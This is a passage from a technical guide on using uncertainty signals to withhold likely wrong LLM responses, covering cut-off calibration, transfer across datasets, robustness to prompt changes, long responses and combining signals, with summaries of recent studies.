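2. Decide what share of good responses the system may withhold. Losing 10% may be acceptable if a person reviews the withheld responses and releases the good ones, but too much if the user simply gets no answer.
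3. Sort the good responses in the calibration set by uncertainty, and place the cut-off so that this share lies above it. With 400 good responses and a limit of 10%, it goes between the 40th and 41st most uncertain.
4. Apply the same cut-off to the test set, and count the bad responses caught and the good ones lost.

The cut-off depends partly on which responses happen to be in the sample used to set it. A cut-off chosen to withhold 10% of 400 good responses will usually withhold about 7% to 13% of new good ones. With 100 responses, the range is about 4% to 16%. Verbalized confidence is also hard to set a cut-off for because it takes few values. If a model states 90% confidence for most of its good answers, a cut-off has to withhold all of these or none, so the share withheld may be far from 10%.

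Some systems instead limit the error rate among released answers. Choosing the loosest cut-off that meets this limit on the calibration set is risky, because the measured error rate can rise and fall as more answers are released, so that cut-off may have passed by luck. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct a case in which a published rule of this kind exceeds its limit even though the new data come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Their method finds a safe cut-off on separate data, then restricts how far the calibration set can loosen it. The resulting guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, not for each cut-off, and doesn't cover new kinds of prompt.

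### What a cut-off does to 1,000 responses

Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are bad, and a cut-off catches 70% of the bad ones while withholding 10% of the good ones:

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Released | 15 | 855 | 870 |

Only about 27% of the withheld responses are bad, but the share of bad responses among those released falls from 5% to 1.7%. The rule withholds 95 good responses for every 35 bad ones. If withholding a bad response removes all of its harm, the rule is better than releasing everything as long as releasing a bad response does more than 95/35, or about 2.7, times as much harm as withholding a good one. Withholding good responses does less harm where most of them are refusals, as in the tests on hostile prompts.

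The 70% is itself uncertain. With 50 bad responses in the test set, its 95% interval runs from about 56% to 81%.

This is also a strong signal. If good and bad responses had normally distributed uncertainties with equal spread, withholding 70% of bad responses and 10% of good ones would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.90. With an AUROC of 0.75, a threshold that withheld 10% of good responses would withhold only about 37% of bad ones. That would be 19 bad responses along with the 95 good ones, so about 16% of the withheld responses would be bad.

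The share of bad responses matters just as much, as it did for the filter on unanswerable questions. If only 10 of the 1,000 responses were bad, the original rule would withhold 7 bad and 99 good ones. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that 85% of the answers flagged by one detector were wrong, although its AUROC was only 0.69. The percentage was that high largely because three quarters of all the answers were wrong. The cut-off flagged 57% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. If 5% of all answers were wrong, the same rates would mean that only about 9% of the flagged answers were wrong.

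### Moving a cut-off to other questions

A cut-off set on one kind of question may be far too strict or too loose for another. For example, a semantic entropy that is unusually high for trivia questions is normal for prompts asking for bakery names.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how far cut-offs miss their targets. They tested 19 signals on Llama-3-8B and 16 of them on GPT-4o-mini, with 500 questions for calibration and 1,000 for testing. For each target share of wrong answers to catch, from 0% to 100%, they set a cut-off on the calibration questions and measured the share it caught in the test. The average gap between the two is the recall error. These are results for a test on trivia (TriviaQA), with cut-offs from other trivia questions, from real Google queries (NQ) and from school mathematics (GSM8K):

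| Signal | Llama, trivia | Llama, queries | Llama, maths | GPT, trivia | GPT, queries | GPT, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Degree-matrix score | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| P(True) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

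A developer who used a P(True) cut-off set on mathematics questions and wanted to catch 70% of Llama's wrong trivia answers might catch 45% or 95% of them, and the average error doesn't show which. Moving cut-offs from trivia to mathematics gave similar errors.

Semantic entropy was among the most stable signals, with an error below 0.08 in every test. The paper says that only two other signals always had errors below 0.10: eccentricity, which measures how widely the samples spread around their centre, and MARS, which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the answer. However, a variant of eccentricity also stayed below 0.10.

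Cut-offs set on the same kind of question weren't always the best. For ten of the 16 signals on GPT-4o-mini, a cut-off set on Google queries had a lower error on trivia than one set on trivia. A cut-off meant to catch a given share of wrong answers depends only on the wrong answers in the calibration set, and GPT-4o-mini probably gave too few wrong answers on trivia to set it precisely.

A signal with a low recall error can still be useless. Random numbers would have an error close to zero, because a cut-off that catches 70% of wrong answers in one set would catch about 70% in any other, along with about 70% of the right ones. Bakman and colleagues don't report how many right answers each cut-off would withhold, so a developer who needs to limit that number has to measure it.

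*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found that cut-offs did substantially worse when reused with a different signal than when reused on a different dataset, since different signals have different distributions of scores.

If a signal ranks responses less accurately on new prompts, changing the cut-off won't fix that. Gulati and Wunder trained probes for three models on GSM8K and tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems, and vice versa. In all six cases, AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than for probes trained on the target set. The models' own verdicts, which need no training, did better than the transferred probes in five of the six. The two sets were also run with different numerical precision and length limits, so the change in questions may not explain the whole drop.

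A developer can watch for such shifts without labels by tracking the share of responses withheld. If the rule in the 1,000-response example starts withholding 30% instead of 13%, either the prompts or the model's responses have changed, and the developer should label a new sample of responses. A steady share is weaker evidence that the rule still works, because the rule may be withholding the wrong responses.

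### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

In *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the best signal changes when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. They computed 12 signals for Llama 2 7B Chat on three question sets. They treated two sets as familiar to the model, CoQA, which contains conversations about a passage, and bAbIQA, which contains questions about short stories, each with a one-word answer. The third, ALCUNA, contains questions about invented entities that cannot be in the training data. They measured response quality in four ways: two scores for similarity to the reference answer, ratings from judge models (Gemma and Vicuna), and ratings by students.

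These are some of the prediction-rejection ratios, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 a random one:

| Signal | CoQA, people | bAbIQA, people | ALCUNA, people | ALCUNA, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.51 | −0.37 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| P(True) | −0.03 | −0.38 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

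Mahalanobis distance is one of the study's two density methods, which measure how unusual a response's internal representation is. By the human ratings, mean token entropy was the best signal on ALCUNA, and eight of the other nine signals beat both density methods and P(True). This contradicts the abstract's claim that density methods and P(True) are superior on unfamiliar questions. On ALCUNA, Mahalanobis distance did come first with either judge model, but P(True) didn't come first with any measure of quality.

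The authors relied mainly on Gemma because its ratings seemed close to people's. On ALCUNA, however, mean token entropy looks excellent with one set of ratings and worse than random with the other. The students rated only 600 responses there, but the smaller sample is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

The ALCUNA prompt also allowed the model to reply "I don't know", and the researchers gave that reply the highest quality score. This stock phrase probably has low token entropy, as stock refusals do, so mean token entropy may have done well partly by separating the phrase from invented answers.

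All 12 signals did better on ALCUNA than on CoQA when judged against the human ratings, so unfamiliar questions don't necessarily make a signal's ranking worse. But the study used only one set of unfamiliar questions and one old model, and it didn't test any thresholds.

*HalluScan* found that, for four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, semantic entropy tended to be slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, perhaps because the models repeated common misconceptions but phrased correct answers in varied ways. The paper reversed the score before reporting AUROC. A deployed system that withheld high-entropy answers would tend to withhold the better ones until someone labelled enough responses to notice the reversal.

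### Typing errors, earlier conversation and misleading prompts

Users make typing errors and ask several questions in a row, so Bakman and colleagues also altered the prompts. Changing one or two characters at random had little effect on how well most signals ranked answers. Adding three earlier questions and answers, whether or not they were on the same kind of task, also did little harm, except to a score based on the model's attention patterns.

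Pushback from a user harms calibration more. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions and then tried to persuade it to change its answers. The calibration error of its token probabilities rose from 6% to 26% on trivia, and by 10 to 14 percentage points on two other datasets. In 24% of the cases where confidence rose after the pushback, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Gemma 2 9B's calibration error rose by only 4 to 6 points. A system that releases answers above a fixed confidence could release many more wrong ones after a user objects.

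Instructions to sound certain can weaken the ranking as well. Bakman and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to be confident, avoid hesitation and answer "with conviction". For GPT-4o-mini, they used an automated search to find the instruction that most damaged three of the signals. Performance fell, especially for GPT-4o-mini's probability-based signals, but it fell less for agreement among samples. The GPT-4o-mini result is close to a worst case because the search was designed to find the most damaging instruction. But a developer might write the Llama instruction simply to make an assistant more decisive.

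Bakman and colleagues measured these effects with the prediction-rejection ratio, which depends only on how the uncertainty scores rank the answers. If typing errors raised every score by the same amount, the ratio would stay the same, but a fixed cut-off would withhold more good answers. An evaluator should therefore apply the chosen cut-off to altered prompts and recount the errors caught and the good answers withheld.

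### Long responses

One score for a whole biography can't show which of its claims are false. Bakman and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini split long responses into claims and compared three ways of scoring each one:

- Treat the claim as the response to the user's original question.
- Generate a question that the claim would answer, and score the claim as the response to that question.
- Generate such a question, have the model answer it again, and score the new answer. If the new answer doesn't match the claim, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty.

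Answering again worked best, and using the original question worked worst. Averaging over five generated questions per claim usually helped further. The signals still ranked claims less well than they ranked short trivia answers. The test covered 50 biographies and 50 descriptions of other subjects per model, with 1,049 to 1,780 claims in each set. GPT-4o-mini labelled the claims using Google searches.

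A cut-off that works for single claims can reject too many good responses if it is applied to whole responses. Suppose it flags 10% of true claims, and a response contains 20 claims, all true. If the flags are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. A system that withheld every response with a flagged claim would withhold most of its good long responses. It could mark or check the flagged claims instead.

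### Combining signals

Different signals miss different errors, so a combination may do better than any one of them. Bakman and colleagues combined all the signals available for each model, using 100 labelled answers to put them on a common scale. These are the prediction-rejection ratios for the best single signal and two of the 17 combinations they tried:

| Method | Trivia, Llama | Trivia, GPT | Maths, Llama | Maths, GPT |
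|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single signal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Plain average of standardized scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Simple averaging was very effective for GPT-4o-mini on trivia, but on mathematics it was worse than the best single signal for both models, so the paper's description of it as very effective doesn't hold in every case. The linear model, which learns a weight for each signal, matched or beat the best single signal in all four cases, with an average gain of about 0.025. Comparing against the best single signal somewhat understates the benefit of combining signals, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which one was best.

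Computing so many signals requires repeated samples, extra queries and, for some, access to the model's internal states. A developer could start by combining two signals that work differently, such as token probability and agreement among samples. The combined score needs its own cut-off, set on labelled responses that were not used to fit the two signals' weights.
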